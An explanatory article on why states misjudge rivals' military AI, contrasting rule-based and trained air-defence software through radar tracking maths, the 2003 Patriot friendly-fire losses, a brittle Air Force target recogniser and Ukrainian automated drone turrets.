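# Misperception of Military AI Between States: Why Capabilities Are Hard to Verify and Why Hard-Coded and Learned Systems Are Confused

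## Military AI and the problem of judging a rival's strength

Misperception of military AI occurs when one state is wrong about what artificial intelligence another state has or how it intends to use it. Such a mistake could begin with an intelligence analyst watching footage of a foreign missile battery. An aircraft comes into range, the launcher turns, and a missile brings the aircraft down. The other evidence, including the crew's movements and the radio silence, suggests that no operator did anything. The analyst's superiors want to know whether the battery "uses AI".

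The battery in the footage may run on rules that engineers wrote in the 1980s, which tell the launcher to fire at anything above a set speed on a set kind of course. Or it may run on a model that a contractor trained last year on recordings of thousands of flights. Both could fire the same missile at the same moment, so the footage doesn't show which one the battery uses. A planner needs to know, because trained models can fail in ways that nobody foresees, and because a state that has made one work in an air-defence battery can probably put one in other weapons.

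Armed forces were interested in AI long before the current boom. *Code Command and Conflict* (2025), from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists early efforts such as DART, a program the US military used in the late 1980s to plan the transport of people and supplies. AI became a strategic priority only around 2017, when the Pentagon started Project Maven to sort through drone footage with machine learning. According to estimates in the paper, global military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and should reach $38.8 billion by 2028. These figures are uncertain because they depend on what the estimators count as AI.

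### What "AI" refers to

Researchers have not settled on a definition of AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019), a volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), uses AI as a catch-all term for techniques that let computers solve problems that used to need a human mind. A battery running on rules from the 1980s could qualify. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) adopts a legal definition from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, which excludes the same battery because it requires an AI system to also learn from data and improve its own behaviour. The analyst could therefore answer the superiors' question either way without being wrong about the battery.

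What counts as AI also changes over time. Boulanin observes that people tend to call the newest computer techniques AI and drop the name once the techniques become ordinary. This causes trouble for diplomats as well as analysts. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) write in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that everyone knows what a ban on all use of poison gas covers, but the parties to a "no AI" rule might not agree on whether it covers a given technology. Wood and colleagues would avoid the word in debates as far as possible and name the particular system instead. That seems right for anyone assessing a rival, and it means separating two questions that the term "AI" lumps together: where a system's decision rules come from, and whether a human takes part in the decision.

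A *hard-coded system* makes decisions by following rules, thresholds and equations that engineers wrote. A *learned system* makes decisions using a model whose parameters a computer fitted to data, a process called machine learning. Hard-coding works well where people understand the problem well enough to write it down. For example, the forces on an aircraft in flight obey known equations, and Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency writes in a chapter of Boulanin's volume that explicit modelling has proved more useful there than machine learning. The difference between a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog is very hard to express mathematically, but engineers can supply many labelled pictures and have a computer adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. "Learning" here means finding statistical relationships in past data, not learning as a schoolchild does.

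### Autonomy with and without learning

*Automation* means handing a task to a machine. *Autonomy* means that the machine performs the task without human intervention. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, 2016) adds that the machine does this through the interaction of its programming with its environment. This definition applies whether the programming is hard-coded or learned.

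In Hagström's account of such a machine, sensors measure the surroundings, and a mathematical model turns the measurements into an estimate of the machine's state, such as its speed, altitude and direction. A calculation then picks an action, and actuators (motors, control surfaces, a firing circuit) carry it out. This loop runs without a human whether engineers write the model as equations or have a computer fit it to data.

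Some experts nevertheless reserve "autonomous" for something more advanced. They call a machine *automatic* if it follows a fixed procedure, like a robotic arm in a factory, *automated* if it copes with some variation but follows prescriptive rules, and *autonomous* if it selects its own course of action from several. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, distinguished automated from autonomous systems in roughly this way in 2016. Hagström disagrees, writing that automatic and autonomous systems do not differ technically. He considers the distinction mainly semantic, with people saying "autonomous" when the automation, the task and the surroundings are all complex. Boulanin grants that the three levels can help in thinking about machines, but finds it difficult in practice to assign a given system to one.

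Predictability is a reasonable argument for the grades. Someone who knows the rules of an automated system can work out what it will do, while the individual actions of an autonomous one may come as a surprise. This distinction is useful to the commander who owns the weapon, but much less so to a rival, who does not have the rules and may find even a simple machine surprising. Hagström's view is safer for an outsider. A battery that fires by itself is autonomous in that function, but it may or may not be able to learn.

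Another way to grade autonomy is by the human's role. A human is "in the loop" when the machine needs human input at some stage, "on the loop" when they supervise and can step in, and "out of the loop" when nobody can intervene. In *automatic mode*, a weapon detects, selects and engages targets unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop.

The table gives one example for each combination of autonomy and learning.

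| | Hard-coded | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| **A human decides** | Decision-support tools of the 1970s, built on decision trees | Palantir's MetaConstellation, with trained vision models that pick out objects for analysts |
| **The machine acts without human intervention** | The Phalanx air-defence gun in automatic mode | A driverless car |

Both examples in which a human decides come from Wood and colleagues. The early support tools led an officer through branching questions that specialists had written by hand. MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir, combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors, and uses trained models to detect and track vehicles and structures in the images. Palantir says users can also write rules that trigger an alert, so the system combines learned and hard-coded parts, a mixture that is probably common.

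Phalanx is a gun with its own radar and a computer that calculates the target's position, aims and fires. The US Navy brought it into service in 1980, when machine learning still had little practical use. Hagström explains that its users need the automatic mode because incoming threats arrive too fast for manual control. The crew exercises its judgement before switching the system on, by following strict procedures to make sure that nothing nearby could be mistaken for an enemy target. A driverless car also acts by itself, but it relies on trained models to perceive the road. Its nearest military counterpart is perhaps "last-mile targeting", a role for AI in weapons that Wood and colleagues discuss, in which software guides a drone's final approach after the link to the operator fails.

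Observers can easily confuse a hard-coded system such as Phalanx with a learned one such as a driverless car, because in both cases they see a machine acting alone. In 2019, Hagström wrote that machine learning was not yet common in weapon systems, probably because developers had trouble testing models whose inner workings they could not follow. That knowledge used to help observers judge which kind of system they were seeing, but an analyst in 2026 should not rely on it.

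A weapon can be autonomous in some functions and not in others. Boulanin prefers to speak of autonomy in particular functions, such as navigation, fault detection or the use of force. A battery may search for aircraft and track them by itself but still wait for a human to order the launch. A weapon can also be only partly learned, since engineers can put one trained component for recognising aircraft into otherwise hard-coded software.

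### Misperception and the security dilemma

A government has to act on some picture of its rivals' capabilities and intentions, whether or not it has good evidence, and it can misread both. Robert Jervis, in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, starts from the premise that to decide how to behave, an actor must predict how others will act, and so must form an image of them and their intentions, which may be inaccurate. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) uses "misperception" broadly to include inaccurate inferences, miscalculated consequences and misjudgements of how others will react to a policy.

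Whether a judgment about a rival proves correct does not show how well it was reasoned. Soon after Hitler took power, Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, concluded that Germany would arm as fast as it could in order to overturn the status quo. He was right, but Jervis sees no clear sign that Vansittart had more evidence or better logic than the military officials who disagreed with him. Conversely, an analyst may have decent grounds for thinking that a rival's weapons battery runs on a trained model when it actually runs on rules.

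Mistakes like this would matter less if states felt able to wait and see. Often they don't, because of the *security dilemma*, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, traced it to groups living side by side with no authority above them. Each fears attack and gathers power to escape the power of others, which makes the others feel less secure and prepare for the worst. In this account, the cycle can continue even if no group wants conquest.

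The standard example comes from Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British saw it as an offensive weapon. Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. Germany did intend its navy as an instrument against Britain, but the Germans also knew that the British fleet could threaten their colonies and trade in any quarrel.

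Warships are among the most visible weapons, yet their purpose was still open to two interpretations. With the missile battery, a neighbour can misjudge the weapon itself. If it mistakes an old rule-based battery for a new learned one, it may start arming against a capability that does not exist.

### Three questions about a rival's capability

When officials ask about a rival's military AI, they are usually asking several questions at once. It helps to ask separately whether the capability exists, how well it works, and how its owner will use it.

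For the battery, the question of existence is whether it contains a trained model. The question of performance is how often it hits its targets, and how well it works in bad weather, under jamming, or against an aircraft unlike any in the training data. The question of use is whether the owner would switch on the automatic mode in a crisis, over which territory and under what orders. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, because a state may own a trained model that works well and never let it fire, or deploy one with great confidence and find that it fails.

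Performance and use were hard to judge long before software was a concern. In 1940 few people expected Germany's armoured offensive to defeat France, and before the war many had greatly overestimated what strategic bombing could do. People knew the tanks and bombers existed but misjudged what they would achieve. Leaders also misjudged whether a rival would use its forces. In the summer of 1939, Hitler doubted that Britain would fight. Jervis argues that only war can determine the true military balance, and that a state's intentions may remain unknowable even afterwards, when all the records are open.

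Existence was the more tractable question, at least for large weapons. AI makes that one hard as well.

### Why states can count missiles but not software

*Verification* is how one state checks another's claims about its weapons or its compliance with an agreement. In nuclear arms control, it has relied largely on missiles, submarines and bombers being big physical objects. New START, the last treaty to cap the number of American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Lamberth and Scharre recount that the parties to some older agreements, including SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, relied on their own intelligence instead of formal inspections.

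Even missiles could not always be identified by sight. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a problem under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked identical from outside but had different warheads, so experts developed a detector that distinguished them by their neutron emissions. The hidden difference was physical, and trained people on both sides could check the reading against an objective standard.

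Software cannot be measured in this way. Technicians can replace a battery's hard-coded program with a trained model without changing the launcher, the radar or the number of missiles. They can also copy the model to fifty other batteries without building anything. The summary of Boulanin's volume says nuclear-armed states could easily misperceive each other partly because AI is software-based, which makes its capabilities difficult to evaluate tangibly. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) compares inspections of nuclear plants with inspections of data centres. Inspectors at a nuclear plant can distinguish power-station fuel from weapons material by measuring how far the operator has enriched the uranium, but at a data centre they would find no physical trace of whether the computers had run permitted or forbidden calculations.

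Access to the software would make it much easier to establish whether a system uses AI, but its performance would still be hard to judge. *AI Verification*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, proposes that outside inspectors examine a system to establish whether it contains any AI and whether that AI could control regulated functions such as the use of force. Fujimoto and Benz note that research into the inner workings of neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI, is not yet mature enough to yield conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Inspectors could therefore confirm that the battery contained a trained model and still disagree about what the model would do.

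## How an air-defence system decides, with written rules and with trained models

In an engagement, an air-defence battery detects an object, tracks it, identifies it, ranks it against other threats, assigns an interceptor to it and fires. Engineers can use written rules for some of these steps and trained models for others, so whether a battery "uses AI" may depend on the step.

### One engagement, step by step

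Detection starts with a radar that sends out pulses and receives echoes. Many echoes come from rain, hills or birds, and the receiver adds noise. A common hard-coded method divides space into cells and compares the energy in each cell with the average in the neighbouring ones. If a cell exceeds that average by a set factor, the software reports a detection. A lower factor catches fainter targets but raises more false alarms, and engineers choose the balance in advance. A learned detector would replace the factor with a model fitted to thousands of recorded echoes or camera images, each with a label such as "drone" or "bird". It could pick up patterns like the flicker of a propeller, which are hard to express as a threshold. Some radars also adjust their pulses as they work, and either written rules or a trained model can control this.

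A single detection gives only a position at one moment. To join detections into a path, tracking software usually relies on the *Kalman filter*, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. The filter uses equations of motion to predict where the object should be next, then compares the prediction with the radar's new measurement. Neither is exact, so it takes a weighted average that favours the more certain of the two. Suppose the filter predicts that a missile is 20,000 metres away, with a typical error of 30 metres, and the radar measures 20,100 metres, with a typical error of 60 metres. The weight on the measurement is

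$$K = \frac{30^2}{30^2 + 60^2} = 0.2$$

and the new estimate is 20,000 + 0.2 × 100 = 20,020 metres. The cycle repeats with the next measurement. The estimate keeps changing, but the equations stay as the engineers wrote them, so a battery can follow a swerving target without having learned anything.

A learned tracker could replace the equations of motion with a model fitted to recorded flights, which might predict the swerve. It could also help when objects fly so close together that the software mixes up their echoes. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for AI software in September 2026, partly because existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects".

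Next, the battery has to identify what it is tracking. In a process called *identification friend or foe* (IFF), it sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with the right code. A valid reply marks the aircraft as friendly. The lack of a reply is weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder won't answer either. Hard-coded software therefore also compares the object's speed, altitude and flight path with thresholds for known kinds of threat. A learned classifier would replace those thresholds with a model fitted to past tracks that people had labelled.

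Hard-coded software ranks threats by extending each track forward to estimate where and when the object will strike, and looking up the value that commanders have assigned to whatever is there. A missile due to hit an airfield in 40 seconds outranks a drone due to reach an empty field in ten minutes. A trained model could learn to rank threats from simulated raids or from the past decisions of experienced officers, in which case it could also learn any bad habits those officers had.

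Assigning interceptors is a problem in optimisation, known as the *weapon-target assignment problem*. In its standard form, the software looks for the assignment that minimises the expected damage:

$$\min_{x}\ \sum_{j=1}^{n} V_j \prod_{i=1}^{m} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j=1}^{n} x_{ij} \le 1 \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad x_{ij}\in\{0,1\}$$

Here *m* is the number of interceptors and *n* the number of targets. $V_j$ is the damage that target *j* would do if it got through, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that interceptor *i* would destroy target *j*. The software chooses $x_{ij}$, which is 1 if interceptor *i* goes to target *j* and 0 otherwise. The product is the probability that target *j* survives everything fired at it, assuming that each shot succeeds or fails independently of the others. The constraint stops the software from using the same interceptor twice.

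Suppose a ballistic missile would do 10 units of damage and a drone 4, and the battery has three interceptors, each with a 70% chance of destroying the missile or a 90% chance of destroying the drone. Sending two at the missile and one at the drone leaves an expected damage of 10 × 0.3² + 4 × 0.1 = 1.3. Sending all three at the missile leaves 4.27, because the drone gets through. Software can check every option in a case this small. With ten interceptors and ten targets, there are ten billion ways to give every interceptor a target, so real systems use mathematical shortcuts. With a learned method, engineers would train a model on many solved examples so that it could propose a good assignment immediately. A model could also supply better estimates of the kill probabilities $p_{ij}$ without changing the formula.

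The problem grows when batteries share their equipment. The U.S. Army's *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires* describes the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), a network that joins the Army's radars and launchers under the principle "any sensor, best weapon". The software can choose among launchers across the network.

Finally, the battery's computer calculates where the target will be when the interceptor arrives and launches the interceptor towards that point. Engineers have little reason to use a trained model for this calculation, since the equations of flight already describe the motion well. In some cases, a person has to approve the launch first.

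### Five radar tracks

Identification is probably the step where the choice between rules and a model matters most, since a mistake there can kill the wrong people. The two methods can agree for a long time and then disagree. In an example with invented numbers, a battery's software receives three facts about each track: its speed, its angle of descent, and whether it gave a valid friend-or-foe reply.

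The hard-coded version classifies a track as a threat only if the track gives no valid reply, flies faster than 250 metres per second and descends more steeply than 5 degrees.

The learned version uses four numbers that a computer has fitted to several thousand labelled tracks. They produce a score:

$$z = -6 + 0.01s + 0.1d - 6f$$

Here *s* is the speed in metres per second, *d* is the angle of descent in degrees, and *f* is 1 for a valid reply and 0 for silence. A standard function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns the score *z* into an estimated probability that the track is a threat. The software classifies the track as a threat if that probability is above 50%.

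| Track | Speed (m/s) | Descent | Valid reply | Three rules | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Friendly fighter | 300 | 10° | Yes | No threat | No threat (under 0.1%) |
| 2. Light aircraft | 60 | 0° | No | No threat | No threat (0.4%) |
| 3. Anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars | 700 | 30° | No | Threat | Threat (98%) |
| 4. Ballistic missile | 1,200 | 50° | No | Threat | Threat (over 99.9%) |
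| 5. Unknown object | 280 | 8° | No | Threat | No threat (8%) |

Anyone who watched only the first four tracks would think the two programs were the same. The fifth narrowly passes all three thresholds, and under the rules the margin makes no difference. The model adds the evidence into one score, and a silent track that is fairly slow and shallow scores too low.

The rules are wrong if the fifth object is a friendly fighter coming in to land with a broken transponder, and the model is wrong if it is a cruise missile. The first error could kill the fighter's crew, and the second lets the missile through. The model's answer also depends heavily on its training data. If the examples had included more cruise missiles and fewer faulty transponders, the fitted constant might have been −3 instead of −6. The model would then have classified the first four tracks the same way but the fifth as a threat,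 with a probability of 65%.

Engineers also correct the two programs differently. An engineer who thinks the rules are too harsh can raise the speed threshold to 290 metres per second and know exactly which tracks the change affects. To correct the model, the engineer adds examples and has the computer fit it again, which can shift all four numbers and change answers that used to be right. People can still read a model with four numbers, but an image-recognition model may have millions, which is too many to read.

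### The automatic modes of Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Three American systems had automatic modes built on written rules long before trained models were practical. The simplest is Phalanx, a ship-mounted gun with its own radar. Its software opens fire if an object is closing on the ship and its speed and course fall within set limits. It also tracks its own shells and corrects its aim based on how far they are from the target, which can look like learning but is a fixed calculation. Phalanx does not send aircraft a friend-or-foe query, so the crew's checks before switching it on matter more.

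Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, gives the crew more control over the rules. Officers enter "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules based on a track's speed, altitude, range and friend-or-foe reply. When a track meets the conditions, Aegis alerts the crew, prepares a shot for approval, or fires unless somebody stops it, depending on the setting. A crew can use the most automatic setting for sea-skimming missiles and keep manual control over everything else. Two identical ships can react differently to the same aircraft if their officers entered different statements.

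Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, has two modes. Hawley, who worked on the system for more than 35 years as an Army engineering psychologist, describes them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise firing, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator halts it. Operators can abort a missile in flight in either mode, but in automatic mode they have few chances to influence the decision before launch.

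An engineer at the main contractor once told Hawley that the company had adapted the rules for the automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's users could tolerate a high risk of mistakes because they would switch it on only in a nuclear war. Patriot operates lower, in airspace it may share with friendly aircraft. Hawley's early studies supported the view that its rules were too "brittle" for this setting, meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode.

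In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley recalls that the Army came home "very full of itself" about the system and began to trust the mode more than it should have. He put his warnings in a 1992 paper, but the Army did not act on them.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, and killed three aircrew.

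The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other signs, including the lack of a friend-or-foe reply. The criteria were very broad because they had to cover the many such missiles in use worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. Its transponder gave no reply, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not show, and the Patriot battery lacked the codes for a second kind of friend-or-foe signal. The Patriot crew's display showed a missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their orders allowed. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the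 track as the Tornado changed course.

This case resembles the fifth track in the example above. The computer applied its rules as the programmers had written them, but the rules were wrong for the situation. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also listed seven other contributory factors, including the faulty transponder, the crew's training and the battery's missing communications equipment. A working transponder would have prevented the classification, so the rules alone did not cause the loss of the Tornado.

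Hawley attributes the loss of the F-18 to a different mistake. After the first loss, commanders left their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire without a second check. Radar interference then produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers back to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, and its onboard seeker found the F-18 instead.

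The same automation had worked well at the job it was designed for. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight certain successes and one probable. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same period. The board judged that a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

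Patriot's error rate depends on whether its friendly-fire incidents are divided by engagements or by observations of friendly aircraft. Two of its eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. But the Defense Science Board estimated that the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could have caused both losses. A rival trying to judge such a system from its combat record would face the same problem, and would usually not know how many times the system had observed friendly aircraft.

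The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley agrees that the Army trusted the system naively, but he doubts that supervision can be made reliable. People are bad at staying alert for hours when nothing happens, and an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The Tornado shootdown supports his doubts, because the crew made the decision to fire but based it on the computer's label. During the war, the Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to engage on its own, even in self-defence. That prevented further accidents, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission.

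### A learned target recogniser that failed in 2021

Trained models can also fail when the situation changes, though the error has a different cause. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The news site Defense One published the original report, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

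The program performed well at first, when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile using a sensor that viewed the scene at an angle. When the testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, its accuracy fell to about 25%. Simpson was more worried that the program estimated its own accuracy at 90%. Someone who trusted that figure would have expected about 10 errors in every hundred identifications, when there would have been about 75.

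A model can make this mistake because it calculates its confidence from patterns it learned in training. If an overhead view matches one of those patterns, the model can report high confidence even though nobody checked whether the pattern is reliable for overhead views. Simpson blamed the people who supplied the wrong training data and thought the Air Force should keep pursuing the technology.

Simpson was describing an experiment in which the viewing angle and the number of missiles had both changed. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", which makes it sound like a weapon failed in the field. The experiment shows that a model's confidence can stay high when its accuracy drops sharply, but it provides little evidence of how often trained recognisers fail in general and no evidence about the models of 2026.

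The original report calls the program "brittle", the same word Hawley uses for Patriot. Investigators could read Patriot's criteria and say that they were too broad, but people had to work out from the recogniser's failure what its training data had lacked. The usual remedy is more data, but the report points out that pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle are harder to collect than pictures of pedestrians. Researchers therefore increasingly train such models on artificial images, which help only to the extent that they resemble real ones.

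### Why weapon developers held back

Developers were slow to put trained models into weapons largely because it was hard to show that the models would work. Before a weapon enters service, its makers have to persuade certifiers that it meets its specification. For the three rules in the example, they can test tracks just above and just below each threshold, and all eight combinations of passing and failing. A large trained model has no such list of thresholds, so they have to test it on many cases and count the errors.

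Measuring a low error rate by counting errors takes many test cases. If a model makes a fatal mistake on one track in 10,000, there is about a 5% chance that it will make none in 30,000 test tracks. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, testers would need about three million trials without an error. Patriot had millions of possible observations in Iraq, so this requirement doesn't seem excessive. The trials also have to resemble the war in which the weapon will be used, and Simpson's recogniser is an example of what happens when they don't. Retraining changes the model, so developers may have to start testing again.

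Hard-coded systems only partly escape these difficulties. Anyone with access could have read Patriot's criteria before 2003, yet the system was still used in war with criteria that investigators later found far too broad. Readable rules make a flaw easier to find if someone asks the right question. They also help a board of inquiry explain what went wrong in an accident and what to change.

### Where air defence uses trained models now

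Cheap, fast drones have weakened this caution. Ayobami (2026) reports in *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones* that Ukraine had installed 12 automated gun turrets in Kyiv by October 2026. The air force spokesman, Yuri Ignat, said the turrets had already shot down jet-powered Russian drones, including the Geran-5, the larger and faster version. He also said the turrets reach only about a kilometre, need a suitable angle of approach, and are no "panacea".

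UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones* describes how the Sky Sentinel turret works. A radar passes on the position of an object, and an optical system finds it. The software has to tell a drone from a bird, track the drone, work out its speed and trajectory, allow for wind resistance and calculate how far ahead to aim a heavy machine gun. Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones* attributes the recognition and tracking to machine vision. Those steps almost certainly rely on a trained model, since nobody has found a good way to write rules for what a distant drone looks like. The aiming could use ordinary ballistics, as Phalanx did in 1980.

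Ignat said the turrets "eliminate the human factor", whereas UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, reported that an operator monitors the system while it aims. Both may be true if the operator's role is to watch and intervene. Neither source said whether the gun needs human permission to fire. The reports agree on the shoot-downs, which makes Sky Sentinel a good current example of a probably learned component in working air defence. Separate Russian reports that an S-350 battery destroyed aircraft without its operators are disputed.

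The US Army has been more open about its plans than about what it has in service. In March 2025, Major General Frank Lozano, who ran the Army's missile programmes, said he wanted "AI-enabled fire control" so that air defence would need fewer soldiers. Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025) reports that the Army would list what operators do at each terminal, identify the data behind each action, write a "decision rubric", and then "code AI algorithms" to apply it. The software would have to hand the decision back to a person at certain trigger points.

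A foreign analyst could read Lozano's statement as a plan for missile batteries run by trained models, but a rubric that people write and programmers code could equally be a hard-coded system labelled "AI". Lozano may have meant a mixture. We can tell from his statement that the Army wanted more automation, but not where the rules would come from.

Seven months later Lozano sounded less sure of the timetable. He still wanted AI-enabled fire control and smaller crews, but he told an Army conference that in the near term "we continue to wait for technology to completely catch up", according to Defense One's *The Army wants AI to help man artillery and air defense units* (2025). The article adds that language models could not yet do the spatial reasoning needed to give a soldier a plan. That judgement was about the models of October 2025, and later ones are considerably stronger. It also concerned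 planning a whole battle, which is much harder than recognising a drone in a camera image. Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who led the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, said in August 2025 that warfare was moving towards autonomous and AI-enabled systems and that air defence was "no exception", according to The Watch.

In November 2025, the defence company Anduril announced that the Army had chosen its Lattice platform to control weapons against drones in a mobile version of IBCS. DefenseScoop's *Army picks Anduril to provide next-gen fire control platform for IBCS-M program* (2025) quotes the company's account of a seven-day trial in Arizona, in which Lattice connected to an unfamiliar sensor and weapon within hours and destroyed all four targets. Four targets is a small sample, since a system that hits half its targets would hit all four in about one of every sixteen such trials.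 The article calls Lattice "AI-powered" but does not specify which of its functions use trained models, so "automates fire control" might describe anything from the Kalman filter to the final decision.

By July 2026, Lozano had a routine for companies offering AI fire control. In *Strategic Landpower Dialogue* (2026), a public interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), he said he first sends them to an Army laboratory in Alabama, where they have to connect their product to the Army's own systems and show that it can exchange data. Programmers for IBCS and its mobile version already work there. Lozano will discuss the product's performance and price only after that. Passing the first stage therefore shows that the software works with the Army's systems, but not how it would handle a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

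These statements show that the Army wants trained models near the decision of when to fire a Patriot battery and that companies are working on it, but not that a trained model makes that decision now. Peck notes that the contractor Northrop Grumman teamed up with the AI firm Camgian in July 2026 to bring AI into air and missile defence, and that BAE and Scale AI have a similar partnership.

The Defense Innovation Unit's request goes furthest towards joining the steps together. The requested software would combine video, satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports, and display results within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably two. It would then issue alerts with confidence scores. These could go to an analyst, a person supervising a machine, or straight into an automated process. Simpson's team noticed in 2021 that a confidence score was wrong, but nobody may be in a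 position to notice such an error if the alert goes straight into an automated process.

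## What a system's behaviour reveals about its software

Suppose the analyst watching the foreign battery gets a much larger record, covering ten thousand engagements, with each aircraft's speed, course and friend-or-foe reply, and whether the battery fired. The analyst still can't prove from this record whether the battery runs on written rules or on a trained model.

### Why no record settles the question

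Engineers could write a table with ten thousand lines, one for each engagement, that makes a battery do what the real one did, plus a final line for every other case. This table is a hard-coded system, and it matches the whole record. The engineers could also train a model on the same engagements. A model with enough adjustable numbers can match any finite set of examples, just as a straight line can pass through any two points. If the battery sometimes reacted differently to identical aircraft, both programs could include an element of chance. Both programs would then match everything the analyst has seen, although they may respond differently to the next aircraft.

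More footage rules out particular programs. In the example with five radar tracks, anyone who saw how the battery treated the unknown object could discard either the three rules or the four-number model. But ruling out those three rules would not rule out a rule-based system, because the engineers could have written a fourth rule.

In some cases, even an unlimited record of a system's behaviour would not show whether it was learned or hard-coded. A computer fitted that model's four numbers to data, but an experienced officer could have chosen the same numbers by judgement, and an engineer could have typed them in. A battery using the fitted numbers would count as learned and one using the officer's numbers as hard-coded, yet both would respond to every aircraft in the same way. "Learned" describes where a program's numbers came from, and once training ends the program is a fixed list of calculations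 like any other.

Engineers can also convert a hard-coded program into a learned one. ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones on avoiding collisions, originally looked up its advice in a large precomputed table. To save memory, researchers trained small neural networks to reproduce that advice, and the networks match it closely but not perfectly. Someone who saw a drone turn away from an airliner could not tell which version it was using.

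Behaviour can still shift the odds, because nobody would really write a table of ten thousand past engagements. Suppose the analyst starts out 30% confident that the battery contains a trained model, which is odds of 3 to 7. The battery then makes a mistake that the analyst considers three times as likely from a trained model as from written rules. The odds become 9 to 7, or about 56%. If the mistake is equally likely from either, the analyst should stay at 30%. The factor of three is the weak point, because estimating it requires knowing how often both kinds of battery make such mistakes, and armed forces publish few cases.

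A system's behaviour most strongly suggests learned software when it performs a task that nobody knows how to write rules for. For example, the Sky Sentinel turret must recognise distant drones on camera.

### Speed, strange mistakes and change over time

Speed is probably the cue that people notice first. If a battery fires within a second of detecting a missile, the analyst can be fairly sure that no operator made the decision. This is evidence of automation but not of learned software, since Phalanx reacts as quickly using written rules. A long delay is also ambiguous, because an operator may be thinking, or the software may be collecting more radar measurements or waiting until the target comes into range.

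The way the delay changes during a raid may be a better clue to the type of software, but the difference can be hard to observe. Software that searches through possible assignments of interceptors has more to search as the number of targets grows, while a trained model can propose an assignment for fifty targets almost as quickly as for five. Engineers can limit the added delay by stopping the search after a set time and using the best answer found so far. Both calculations may also take only a fraction of a second, and the analyst sees only the launcher, which needs several seconds to turn.

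Strange mistakes don't reliably show that a system uses a trained model. Trained models, like the US Air Force's overconfident target recogniser, are known for them, but written rules can produce mistakes that look just as odd. Patriot, which used written rules, shot down a British Tornado in 2003, and a witness might well have blamed an erratic AI. Faulty sensors, jamming and tired crews also cause odd results with any software.

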